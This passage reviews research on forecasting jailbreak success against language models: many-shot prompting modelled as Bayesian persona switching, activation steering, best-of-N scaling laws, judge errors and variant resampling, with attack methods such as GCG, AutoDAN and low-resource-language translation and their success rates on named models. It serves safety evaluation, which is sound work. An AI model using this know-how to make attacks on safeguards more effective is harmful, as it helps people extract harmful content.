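All these forecasts assume that future conditions resemble those of the test. For repeated attempts, each request must keep the same p, so new attempts must use the same attack without adjusting it based on earlier results. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that refine their prompts as they go, but the persistent searches that broke newer models in 2026 often do this. Feng and colleagues describe α and β as properties of a particular combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so a tester would have to measure α and β again if any of these changed.

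Forecasts of the riskiest query assume that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately violated this assumption in the password game by testing only the mildest family of prompts and forecasting the results of the others, which raised the mean squared error from 3.1 to 13.8. They also proved that, in a large enough deployment, two distributions can be very similar by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases. A general check that the test queries resemble real traffic therefore can't guarantee an accurate forecast.

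Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for it. Their forecasts also depend on which queries happen to be in the test set, and include no uncertainty estimates. The largest deployments in their experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set, whereas a popular service receives billions of queries. They expect the line to extend that far but lacked the resources to check. They suggest continuing to measure p after release and updating the forecast as real queries arrive, so that it depends less on the original test set.

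## Late 2024 to March 2026: steady evidence can produce a sudden switch

Unlike repeated attempts, extra shots can change p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, so a forecast has to model the effect of each shot. Several groups have done this with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

On their reading, a language model has learned from its training text to write as many personas, including an assistant that refuses harmful requests and one that complies. The model's answer is a mixture of these two personas, and the weight of each depends on how well it explains the prompt. Because of safety training, the refusing persona starts with nearly all the weight. Each shot shows an assistant complying, which is evidence for the compliant persona.

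Under Bayes' rule, each shot multiplies the odds on the compliant persona by how many times more probable the shot is under that persona than under the other. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 10,000 and each shot is twice as probable under the compliant persona, so the odds double with every shot. The compliant persona's weight is then 0.3% after 5 shots, 9% after 10, 62% after 14 and 99% after 20. Most of the change comes within a few shots, even though every shot provides equally strong evidence.

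### A law with a prior

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula that researchers can fit to data. With two personas, the probability that the model gives the kind of answer shown in the shots is

P(n) = [ρ₊·P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊·P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋·P₋^(Kn)].

Here n is the number of shots, and the priors ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the weights of the compliant and refusing personas before any shots. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of such an answer under each persona. K is the efficiency, which allows a shot to count for more or less than one full update. The expression is an average of P₊ and P₋, with odds of (ρ₊/ρ₋)·(P₊/P₋)^(Kn) on the compliant persona.

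The prior odds and K have different effects on how many shots an attacker needs. In the doubling example, the personas reach equal weight after about 13 shots. Making the prior odds a thousand times worse for the attacker adds only ten shots, because ten doublings multiply the odds by about a thousand. Halving K doubles the number of shots, from about 13 to about 27 in this example, and it would also double a larger number.

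Arora and colleagues compared this law with three others. One was the power law of Anil and colleagues, and another was the "bounded" version of it, which stays finite at zero shots. The third was a logistic curve, which is S-shaped in the logarithm of n. For the first test they trained small models from scratch on sequences from five artificial sources, each with its own statistical pattern. They fitted each law either to a whole curve or to its beginning, and in the second case measured the error on the rest. These are the typical errors as a share of the average probability:

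| Data used for the fit | Bayesian | Power law | Logistic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole curve | 2.8% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| First 5% | 4.9% | 6.2% | 8.1% | 11.4% |
| First 10% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 5.7% |
| First 20% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 3.6% |

Within the range of the data, the four laws fit almost equally well. The Bayesian law extrapolated best from the first 5% of the curve, when a forecast is most useful, but the plain power law did as well from the first 10%.

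On seven public chat models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the laws' average errors in fitting whole curves ranged only from 16.0% to 16.8%, and most differences were not statistically significant. The error depended far more on the type of prompt than on the choice of law. For Llama 3.1 405B, the Bayesian law's error was at most 1.5% on yes/no personality questions but 35% on harmful requests, where the team measured the probability of a fixed compliant opening phrase.

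### What alignment changed

The advantage of the Bayesian law is that its constants have a meaning. Arora and colleagues fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. That training lowered the prior of the harmful behaviours, but with enough shots the weight of the harmful persona still approached 100%. They concluded that alignment reduces the prior probability of harmful behaviour without reducing the model's ability to learn it from examples. Anil and colleagues had reached a similar view after finding that safety training raised their line but barely changed its slope.

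The fitted constants suggest that the training changed more than the prior. After the training, K fell from 0.155 to 0.064 on the psychopathy questions and from 0.109 to 0.026 on the narcissism questions. On harmful requests K rose, but P₊ fell from 0.85 to 0.39, so the compliant persona had become less likely to use the compliant phrase. K alone doesn't determine how fast the model learns, since the evidence in each shot also depends on the ratio of P₊ to P₋. There is good evidence that examples eventually bring the behaviour back in this model, but not that they do so as easily as before.

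The experiments with artificial sources suggest that the amount of training matters. Arora and colleagues trained their small models further on only one of the five sources. A little training shifted the prior strongly but left the per-example terms mostly intact. More training eroded the models' knowledge of the other four sources, and larger models needed more of it before the suppressed patterns stopped returning. The team suggests that developers use too little computing power for alignment, compared with the original training, to remove what a model knows. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning flattened the many-shot curve on most of their test sets, which suggests that learnability can also change when training targets it.

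### Do models update like this?

Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian, because other formulas fit just as well. Coin flips allow a more direct test, since anyone can calculate the correct update. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) listed flips in a prompt and measured the probability a model gave to heads on the next flip. Without any flips in the prompt, every model they tested gave heads a higher probability than tails. Stating plainly that the coin was biased had little effect on base models' predictions, but including actual flips moved those predictions towards the true rate.

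The team then changed the coin from 75% heads to 25% heads halfway through a series of 100 flips. Standard Bayesian updating, which counts all flips equally, matched the general shape of the models' predictions. A version that gradually discounts older flips matched much better. Discounting limits how much evidence can build up. If each new flip reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5%, the total weight of all flips never exceeds the equivalent of 20 flips, however long the series.

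### Equal steps, then a switch

A model of many-shot prompting therefore has to allow for evidence that grows more slowly than the number of shots. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed one in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. It describes the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds on the target persona:

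log-odds = b + γ·N^(1−α).

N is the number of shots, b is the log-odds before any shots, and γ and α set how fast evidence accumulates. Bigelow and colleagues assume, following the power law of Anil and colleagues, that the evidence in the nth shot shrinks as n^(−α). Adding up N such terms gives approximately a constant times N^(1−α). The probability of an answer that matches the persona is then a sigmoid, or S-shaped, function of the log-odds:

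probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

In an invented case with b = −8, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are −8 plus the square root of N. Each row of this table adds two units of log-odds:

| Shots | Log-odds | Probability of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 16 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 36 | −2 | 12% |
| 64 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 2 | 88% |
| 144 | 4 | 98% |
| 196 | 6 | 99.8% |

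The first two steps together raise the probability by less than two percentage points. The two steps on either side of 64 shots together raise it by 76 points. The last two steps barely change it, because the model already gives the persona's answer nearly every time.

The switch can be much sharper than this. With b = −80 and γ = 10, it still falls at 64 shots, but the probability of failure is 1 in 22,000 at 49 shots, 7% at 60 and 92% at 68. Someone who sampled a thousand answers at 49 shots would almost certainly see no failures and might conclude that the model was safe at that length. Measuring log-odds instead would give −80 with no shots, −30 at 25 and −10 at 49, which is enough to calculate b, γ and α and to place the switch at 64.

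So a sudden failure can still be predictable. Water that warms by one degree a minute starts to boil suddenly, but you can predict when with a thermometer. Log-odds can give similar warning of a failure, but only if the pressure on the model shifts them before its behaviour changes. A planted trigger, such as the change of year in the sleeper agent experiment, might not shift them in advance.

### Adding pressure from inside

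Bigelow and colleagues combined the shots with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. They averaged the activity recorded after answers that matched a persona, then subtracted the average for answers that did not. Adding m times this difference at one layer of the network pushes the model towards the persona when m is positive and away from it when m is negative.

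Their model treats steering as a change of prior. It adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains:

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α),

where a is the effect of one unit of steering. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point, the number of shots at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

If a is 2 in the invented case with the gentler switch, then N* = (8 − 2m)². Steering with m = 1 moves the crossover from 64 shots to 36, and m = −1 moves it to 100. The effect of the same steering on the probability depends on how many shots are in the prompt. With 4 shots, m = 1 raises the probability from 0.2% to 1.8%, and with 36 shots it raises it from 12% to 50%. A prompt that looks nearly harmless in a test may therefore bring the model close enough to a switch that a small additional influence can complete it.

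### The persona experiments

The main tests used five sets of yes/no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Three sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two covered moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer was "yes" for half of the questions, so the model could not match the persona by always agreeing.

For each set, Bigelow and colleagues combined 25 shot counts, from 0 to 128, with 29 steering strengths. For every combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts, and they fitted the four constants to those averages. They tested the fit by repeatedly leaving out a few neighbouring steering strengths and predicting the results for them.

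| Model | Correlation with held-out results | Correlation with actual crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A chart of shots against steering has one region where the persona dominates and another where it doesn't. Near the boundary, a small change in either quantity shifted behaviour sharply. Llama-3.1-70B followed the same formula, with a held-out correlation of 0.98, but it adopted the personas after only a few shots. The formula also worked, with a correlation of 0.96, on a task that required the model to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news.

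These are strong results for a formula with four constants, but the test was easier than a safety forecast would be. The team held out steering strengths rather than shot counts, so the constants were fitted to data from every shot count up to 128. The correlations therefore do not show that a tester could predict behaviour at 128 shots from measurements at 10. A high correlation is also easier to get when many results lie near 0% or 100%, as they did here once the model had adopted a persona.

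At large steering strengths, the formula no longer held, and the models' answers drifted towards an even split between yes and no, even after many shots. Steering had no clear effect on another small model, Phi-4-mini.

The formula describes averages over 100 prompts with different examples and questions, and Bigelow and colleagues note that it fits these averages better than it fits the raw data. The experiments therefore show that average behaviour switches predictably, but they don't show how sharp the switch is for any one prompt.

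### Looking for the hidden quantity

Log-odds calculated from a model's answers describe its behaviour, so a gradual rise in them is better evidence if something inside the model rises too. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for such a change in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model lists of statements, with each list coming from one of three personas (psychopathic, agreeable or interested in science). They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each list and calculated which mixture of the three personas' typical patterns matched it most closely.

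| Psychopathic statements in the prompt | Psychopathic share of the mixture |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 16 | 60% |
| 64 | 73% |
| 128 | 95% |

The share also took intermediate values when the evidence was mixed. In lists of 32 statements that combined two personas, it tracked the proportion of psychopathic statements almost perfectly. Yan and colleagues then switched to the yes/no format with five personas to compare the internal measure with behaviour. As they added examples, the measure's correlation with the log-odds of the persona's answer was 0.92 on Llama and 0.97 on Qwen-2.5-7B.

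This supports the idea that a gradual internal change underlies the switch, but the evidence is observational because the team did not alter the persona patterns in these models to see whether the answers changed. The mixture also accounted for only 5% of the variation in the model's activity with four statements in the prompt, compared with 72% with 128.

Researchers also disagree about how fast evidence accumulates. In the controlled tasks of *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), it grew in proportion to the number of examples, without the slowdown that Bigelow and colleagues built into their formula. This difference would change the forecast in the invented case, where the first 16 shots raise the log-odds from −8 to −4. If evidence kept accumulating at that average rate, the crossover would come at 32 shots instead of 64.

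### From personas to harmful requests

A yes/no question about personality has a one-word answer, and neither answer does any harm. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, applied the same reasoning to harmful requests. They tested seven models that accept both images and text, and used an automatic judge to count successful attacks. These are the success rates of the text attacks on the two proprietary models:

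| Harmful examples | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 19% |
| 4 | 29% | 38% |
| 8 | 36% | 40% |
| 12 | 47% | 51% |

The team fitted a sigmoid to part of its data to predict success rates from the number of harmful examples, their share of the prompt, the strength of the attack and the variety of topics. Its predictions for the held-out settings were off by about three percentage points on average. This tests jailbreak forecasting more directly than the persona experiments did, but only on short prompts.

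The formula assumes that every harmful example adds the same amount of evidence, but the table does not fit this assumption well. For GPT-5.4, the first four examples raised the log-odds of success by 1.2, the next four by 0.3 and the last four by 0.5. Most of the increase came early, as it would if evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples.

Success rates also rose without a sudden switch. But they are averages over many requests, so individual requests with different priors could still switch abruptly at different points.

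## March to September 2026: is the curve a power law at all?

Forecasts of repeated attacks depend on how the curve continues beyond the data. Hughes and colleagues extended a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the Beta distribution that Feng and colleagues used leads to a power law at large N. Two papers from 2026 report that attack failure can fall faster than a power law. One attributes this to the strength of the attack, the other to the spread of difficulty among requests and the size of the test set. If either is right, a developer who extends a power law may overestimate how many attempts the hardest requests will take to succeed. The dispute is only about forecasting the average, and both sides assume that a request's chance of failure stays the same from one attempt to the next.

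### Weak and strong attacks

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) repeatedly sampled answers from Llama and OLMo chat models and used another language model, Mistral-7B, to judge them. They sent harmful requests either alone or with an adversarial text added. The added texts came from GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes compliance more likely, and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts through selection and mutation.

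With no added text or a weak one, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts fell roughly as N^(−ν), a power law with exponent ν. With a strong one it fell as N^(−ν)·e^(−μN). The second factor hardly matters while N is far below 1/μ, and takes over once N is well above it. Two invented curves with ν = 0.3 show the difference:

| Attempts | Still unbroken, μ = 0 | Still unbroken, μ = 0.001 |
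|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 25% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 4.6% |
| 10,000 | 6.3% | 0.0003% |

The team's minimal model extends the theorem of February 2025, which derived a power law from requests with widely different success rates. Let P be the chance that one answer to a given request is safe, so all N answers are safe with probability P^N. Halder and colleagues assume that P has an upper limit across requests, written e^(−μ), and that the share of requests within a small fraction ε of this limit is about c·ε^ν. At large N, the average of P^N is then approximately

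c·Γ(ν+1)·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN).

Dividing every P by the upper limit separates the two factors. The limit contributes e^(−μN) to every request. The rescaled probabilities reach up to 1, so the earlier theorem applies to their average and gives N^(−ν).

So μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, the limit is 1, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has a 0.1% chance of failure on each attempt, μ is about 0.001, as in the right-hand column.

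Halder and colleagues also built a mathematical stand-in for a language model using the physics of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. An injected prompt acts like a magnetic field that pulls the output towards unsafe answers. Short prompts act as a weak field and give a power law, while long prompts act as a strong field and give exponential decline. A simple mechanism can therefore satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but this doesn't show that language models contain such a mechanism.

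The main trends in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* held for models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters and on two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. But an attack that is strong against one model may be weak against another. Under attack, the curve for a model Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed nearly straight on logarithmic axes, while the curve for Llama-3.2-3B bent. They conclude that the power law persists for stronger models.

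Another possibility is that a more resistant model has a small μ above zero. The exponential factor becomes visible only after roughly 1/μ attempts, so an experiment that ended sooner would record only the straight part of the curve.

### A log-normal spread of difficulty

In September 2026, Marco Biroli of the University of Chicago disputed both laws in *Escaping Alignment*. Biroli argues that attack failure has no fixed exponent and that an exponential regime can appear because the test set is small.

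Biroli instead assumes that p, the per-attempt success rate, is log-normal across requests, meaning that −log p follows a bell curve. For example, half of all requests might have a p below 1%, with one standard deviation corresponding to a factor of ten in p.

| Value of p | Share of requests below it | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | |
| 0.1% | 16% | 3-fold |
| 0.01% | 2.3% | 7-fold |
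| 0.001% | 0.13% | 17-fold |
| 0.0001% | 0.003% | 43-fold |

As with the locks, the share still unbroken after N attempts is roughly the share with p below 1/N. The number of locks halved with each tenfold drop in p, which produced a power law, but here the share shrinks by a larger factor with every row. On logarithmic axes, the curve's slope, which Biroli calls the local exponent, steepens roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N and never approaches a constant.

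Biroli tested this on two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 10,000 attempts at each of 400 AdvBench requests. The attack added random noise to the numbers that represent the words inside the model, leaving the text itself unchanged. On the 3B model, with Granite Guardian as the judge, the local exponent rose from about 0.1 at 2 attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

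The upper end of that range is weak evidence for the log-normal law, because the hardest request was already beginning to dominate the average, and this steepens the curve for a different reason. The 7B model is a cleaner case. Up to 5,000 attempts, no single request accounted for more than half of the average failure rate. Biroli measured these local exponents with Granite and with the HarmBench classifier as judges:

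| Attempts | Granite | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

The exponent rises steadily under both judges. The rise is much milder than on the 3B model, but a single hard-to-jailbreak request can't explain it.

### When only the hardest request is left

The average over any finite test set eventually falls exponentially, as it does for the locks. How soon this happens depends on the hardest request. Suppose one set has four requests, with p at 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and a second set has the same four plus a fifth with p at 0.001%.

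| Attempts | Four requests, average unbroken | Five requests, average unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 85% |
| 100 | 57% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0% | 0.001% |

With four requests, the average falls slowly up to 10,000 attempts and then drops sharply, because only the hardest request is left. After that, the local exponent is about N times that request's p, so it grows without limit as N increases. Adding one harder request means the sharp drop starts after ten times as many attempts, even though the model is the same.

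Halder and colleagues' formula would also fit this collapse. In a finite test set, even the safest request has some chance of failure unless it is unbreakable, so a fit can find a μ above zero even if the wider population of requests has no such limit.

Biroli looked for this effect in random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the log-normal curve until its hardest request dominated, which happened later in larger subsets. With all 400 requests, the 3B model's local exponent rose sharply from about 2 to about 100.

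This is good evidence that the size of the test set caused the exponential regime in Biroli's data, but weaker evidence about the data of Halder and colleagues. They produced their added texts with GCG and AutoDAN, and Biroli says that the log-normal model does not describe iterative attacks like these. A strong adversarial text might impose a real minimum on p.

### Different quantities on the vertical axis

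Some of the disagreement arises because the papers plot different quantities. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to −log(ASR), while Biroli measures the failure rate, 1 − ASR. Halder and colleagues prove their theorem for the failure rate but plot −log(ASR). The two quantities nearly match at high success rates, but at 10% success, −log(ASR) is 2.3 and the failure rate is 0.9.

A curve that is perfectly straight in one plot is therefore bent in the other. Suppose −log(ASR) is exactly a·N^(−b), and call this quantity y. The failure rate is then 1 − e^(−y), and its local exponent is

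b·y/(e^y − 1).

When success is rare, y is large and the local exponent is close to zero. As success approaches 100%, the exponent rises towards b. The illustrative curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a = 3.2 and b = 0.28, has a local exponent of 0.04 after one attempt, 0.17 after 100 and 0.25 after 10,000. The exponent of the failure rate would therefore change with the number of attempts even if the data fitted the curve proposed by Hughes and colleagues exactly.

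But this effect can't push the exponent above b. When Biroli fitted their law to the first 100 attempts on the 7B model, the law's local exponent stayed between 0.13 and 0.28. The measured exponent was 0.65 by 3,000 attempts under the HarmBench judge. The choice of axis can explain the early drift, but not the rest.

The mismatch doesn't explain the bend that Halder and colleagues found either. If the failure rate were an exact power law, their plot of −log(ASR) would start steep and flatten into a straight line, which would partly hide a downward bend.

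Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran fitted a third shape, a saturating exponential, in which success approaches a ceiling and each equal increase in effort shrinks the remaining gap by the same factor. They measured effort in computing operations across four types of attack, some of which refine their prompts step by step. Their result therefore doesn't contradict a law for independent attempts.

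### Forecasts to 10,000 attempts

Biroli fitted three laws to data from up to 100 variants of every request, then compared their forecasts for up to 10,000. This table shows the typical factor by which each law's forecast of the share of unbroken requests was off beyond 100 attempts. A factor of 1 would be perfect, and 2 means the forecast was double or half the true share.

| Model and labels | Power law | Beta law | Log-normal law |
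|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Granite | 20 | 1.64 | 1.22 |
| 3B, HarmBench | 2.62 | 1.55 | 1.04 |
| 3B, both judges agree | 1.72 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 7B, Granite | 1.97 | 1.94 | 1.23 |
| 7B, HarmBench | 1.61 | 1.72 | 1.07 |
| 7B, both judges agree | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.05 |

The log-normal law did best in all six cases. The Beta law was far better than the power law on the 3B model but about the same on the 7B model. The differences also depend on how far ahead the laws forecast. On the 3B model with Granite's labels, the Beta and log-normal forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and differed only beyond that. This fits the good results Feng and colleagues reported for forecasts from 100 to 1,000 attempts.

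The log-normal forecasts needed a lot of data, though. For each request, Biroli sampled 300 answers to each of 100 variants, or 30,000 answers in total, to predict the outcome of 10,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues used 100 answers per request.

A developer also needs forecasts for requests outside the test set. Biroli fitted the laws to a random half of the requests and predicted the results for the other half. With the HarmBench labels, or with only the answers both judges flagged, the log-normal law missed by a factor of 1.05 to 1.16 and the Beta law by 1.27 to 1.61. With Granite's labels on the 3B model, the errors grew to factors of 2.9 and 3.9, because one or two requests determined the end of each curve.

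The test covers only one type of noise and two models from one family. Biroli also tried random changes to the text, like those of Hughes and colleagues, on the 3B model. The spread of difficulty again looked log-normal, but this experiment used only 100 variants per request, so it did not test the long forecast.

### How judge errors bend the curve

A judge's false alarms add up over repeated attempts just as real successes do. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues note in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) that if a judge wrongly flags each safe answer with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N answers is 1 − (1 − f)^N. If f is 0.1%, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each request.

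False alarms also change the shape of the curve. A request survives an attempt only if the answer is safe and the judge doesn't flag it by mistake, so its chance of surviving is (1 − p)(1 − f). Over N attempts, false alarms multiply every request's chance of surviving by (1 − f)^N, so they multiply the average by the same factor. With f at 0.1%, this turns the μ = 0 column in the first table into the μ = 0.001 column. A judge's false alarms can therefore produce the same exponential factor that Halder and colleagues attribute to strong attacks.

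They used the same judge with and without the added texts, so a constant error rate would not explain why only strong attacks bent the curve. But a judge's error rate can depend on the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, the measured success rate was 96% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% with a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. On one of the tested models, 31 of 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English.

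Missed harmful answers have a different effect. If a judge misses a random half of them, every small p is roughly halved, and the attacker appears to need about twice as many attempts. If it misses every harmful answer to certain requests, those requests never count as broken and the curve levels off, as two of Hughes and colleagues' curves did after human review.

Biroli checked both judges by labelling 500 of the 3B model's answers by hand, without seeing the verdicts. An answer counted as harmful even if it gave only part of what was requested. After weighting the sample to represent all 4 million answers, Biroli estimated that 14% of the answers Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench and 88% for answers that both flagged. But HarmBench caught only 30% of the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged, while Granite caught 85%.

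Both judges also missed some harmful answers. Of 96 labelled answers that both had passed, three were harmful. At that rate, the 3.8 million answers that both passed would include about 120,000 harmful ones, roughly four times as many as the two judges caught between them. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only three harmful answers, but it shows that a precise judge can still greatly understate p.

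Granite's false alarms were most damaging on the hardest requests, which determine the end of the curve. On the 20 hardest, only 2 of the 97 answers that Granite alone flagged were harmful. Its false alarms made up about 1.4% of all answers to these requests, enough to make each request look broken within a few hundred attempts. The location of the exponential regime therefore depended heavily on the judge. With Granite's labels, the hardest request takes over at about 110 attempts. With HarmBench's labels, five of the 400 requests were still unbroken after 10,000 attempts, and Biroli's law predicts the takeover at about 20,000.

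Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem without any jailbreak. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, once each in one experiment and 100 times each in another, and scored the answers in three ways.

| Judge | Success with 1 answer | Success with 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written scoring rules | 0% | 50% |

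The three judges agreed perfectly when each request got one answer, but differed by up to 50 percentage points when each got 100. The search for refusal phrases counted any answer without one as a success, including incoherent text. One researcher read the answers and informally estimated the success rate at about 42%. Repetition therefore exposed real failures, but more than half of the successes from the phrase search were probably false.

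### Which data would decide

The two accounts predict different results for larger test sets. In the invented log-normal example, the hardest of 100 requests would typically have a p of about 1 in 30,000, and the hardest of 10,000 requests about 1 in 700,000. If the collapse comes from the limited number of requests, it should take roughly twenty times as many attempts to appear in a test set 100 times larger. If a strong attack gives every request some minimum chance of failure, the collapse should appear after about the same number of attempts regardless of the number of requests.

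The test would have to use attacks as strong as those of Halder and colleagues, and run long enough for them to succeed on the hardest requests. Researchers would also have to check the flagged answers to those requests by hand, because a constant rate of false alarms would keep the collapse in the same place too.

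## September 2026: how sharp is the boundary around a single request?

A best-of-N curve can't show whether every variant of a request works some of the time or a few variants work every time. In both cases, if 5% of attempts at a request succeed, the chance that 100 attempts with fresh variants all fail is 0.95^100, or 0.6%.

The cases come apart when a tester samples each variant more than once. Suppose the tester makes 100 attempts as ten completions of each of ten variants. If every variant has a 5% success rate, the result is still 0.6%. But if 5% of variants always succeed, nine of every ten completions are wasted, and the request stays unbroken whenever all ten variants are of the kind that never succeeds. The chance of that is 0.95^10, or 60%. This table adds a request that lies between the two and shows the chance that each is still unbroken after 100 attempts:

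| Variants of the request | 100 variants, 1 completion each | 10 variants, 10 completions each | 1 variant, 100 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed 5% of the time | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10% succeed half the time, the rest never | 0.6% | 35% | 90% |
| 5% always succeed, the rest never | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |

In general, a variant with success rate p resists M completions with probability (1 − p)^M, so a request resists N variants with probability

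[average of (1 − p)^M over its variants]^N.

When M is 1, only the average of p matters. When M is larger, variants with p near zero keep the average chance of M straight failures high, just as the hardest locks did. This effect grows as the variants differ more in p, so a tester can measure how much they differ by making the same total number of attempts at two values of M and comparing the results.

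### Two explanations of death

Toxicologists face a similar problem in explaining why the share of animals that a poison kills rises smoothly with the dose. One explanation, individual tolerance, is that each animal has its own threshold and dies if the dose exceeds it. Another, stochastic death, is that all animals have the same threshold and die at random above it. The standard statistical methods assumed individual tolerance, but Newman and McCloskey (2000), in *The Individual Tolerance Concept Is Not the Sole Explanation*, argued that stochastic death could also explain the usual curve.

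Repeated exposure can distinguish stochastic death from individual tolerance. *A Method to Predict and Understand Fish Survival Under Dynamic Chemical Stress* (Ashauer, Thorbek and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a pulse of poison that kills 50 of 100 fish. Once the survivors have fully recovered, they receive an identical pulse. Under stochastic death it kills 25 of them, because each fish again has a 50% chance of dying, while under individual tolerance it kills none, because every fish that the dose could kill is already dead. Ashauer and colleagues treat the two models as extreme cases, expect real behaviour to lie between them, and recommend using both.

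Variants of a request correspond to the fish, and completions to the pulses. Sampling a second completion from each variant that failed the first time shows whether those variants failed by chance or tend to fail.

The test is harder to interpret with animals, because damage from the first pulse may carry over to the second. Ashauer, O'Connor and colleagues explained in *Death Dilemma and Organism Recovery in Ecotoxicology* (2015) that assuming death is stochastic also implies faster recovery, so a researcher can't settle how animals die without settling how fast they recover. Toxicologists still disagree. *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide* tested the two explanations on beetles, Ashauer published a response, and the beetle researchers replied with a *Rebuttal to Correspondence* (2024). This problem doesn't arise with language models,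 because each completion starts afresh.

### Do successful variants work twice?

Hughes and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2024. They took the variants that had produced a harmful answer and sampled each one 100 more times. At temperature 1, the share of harmful answers ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an average of 29% over six text models. At temperature 0, the average was 33%. (The paper's own summary gives 32% and 47%, which don't match its figures for the individual models.)

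At temperature 0, most variants succeeded either nearly every time or almost never. Sampling at temperature 0 would produce this split even if the underlying probabilities changed gradually from one variant to the next, so the split doesn't by itself show a sharp boundary. If an answer begins with "Sorry" 51% of the time and "Sure" 49% of the time at temperature 1, the model always begins with "Sorry" at temperature 0. A tiny change in the prompt could reverse the percentages, and the model would then always begin with "Sure". The results at temperature 1 are therefore better evidence about the underlying probabilities.

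Those results also need careful interpretation because Hughes and colleagues resampled only variants that had already succeeded once, and an attack is more likely to find strong variants than weak ones. Suppose nine in ten variants of a request succeed 1% of the time and the tenth succeeds 41% of the time. The average success rate is 5%, but about four in five successes come from the strong variants, so a variant that the attack finds will work again 34% of the time on average. In general, if p is a variant's success rate, the expected repeat success rate is the average of p² divided by the average of p.

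Because of this selection effect, the figures can be used to judge how much the variants differ. If all variants of a request were alike, a successful one would work again no more often than any other. Schaeffer's team estimated that, on most models, about 1% to 10% of attempts succeeded even on the easiest requests. Repeat rates of 15% to 46% are well above that, so some variants must be much stronger than others. But the rates are far below 100%, so many of the successful variants were not reliable.

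The full attack at temperature 0 suggests the same. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the share of requests it broke by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Since sampling at temperature 0 has almost no randomness, nearly all of the remaining successes must come from differences between variants. When Hughes and colleagues instead repeated the original wording 500 times at temperature 0, the success rate barely rose on any text model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

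Repeating the original wording at temperature 1 helped more, but still much less than altering it. With 500 attempts, altering the wording broke 22 times as many requests as repeating it on GPT-4o, and 3.5 times as many on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The gap was smaller on the open model Llama-3.1-8B, where Zhang and colleagues found that 100 repeats broke 52 of 100 requests and 100 altered attempts broke 89.

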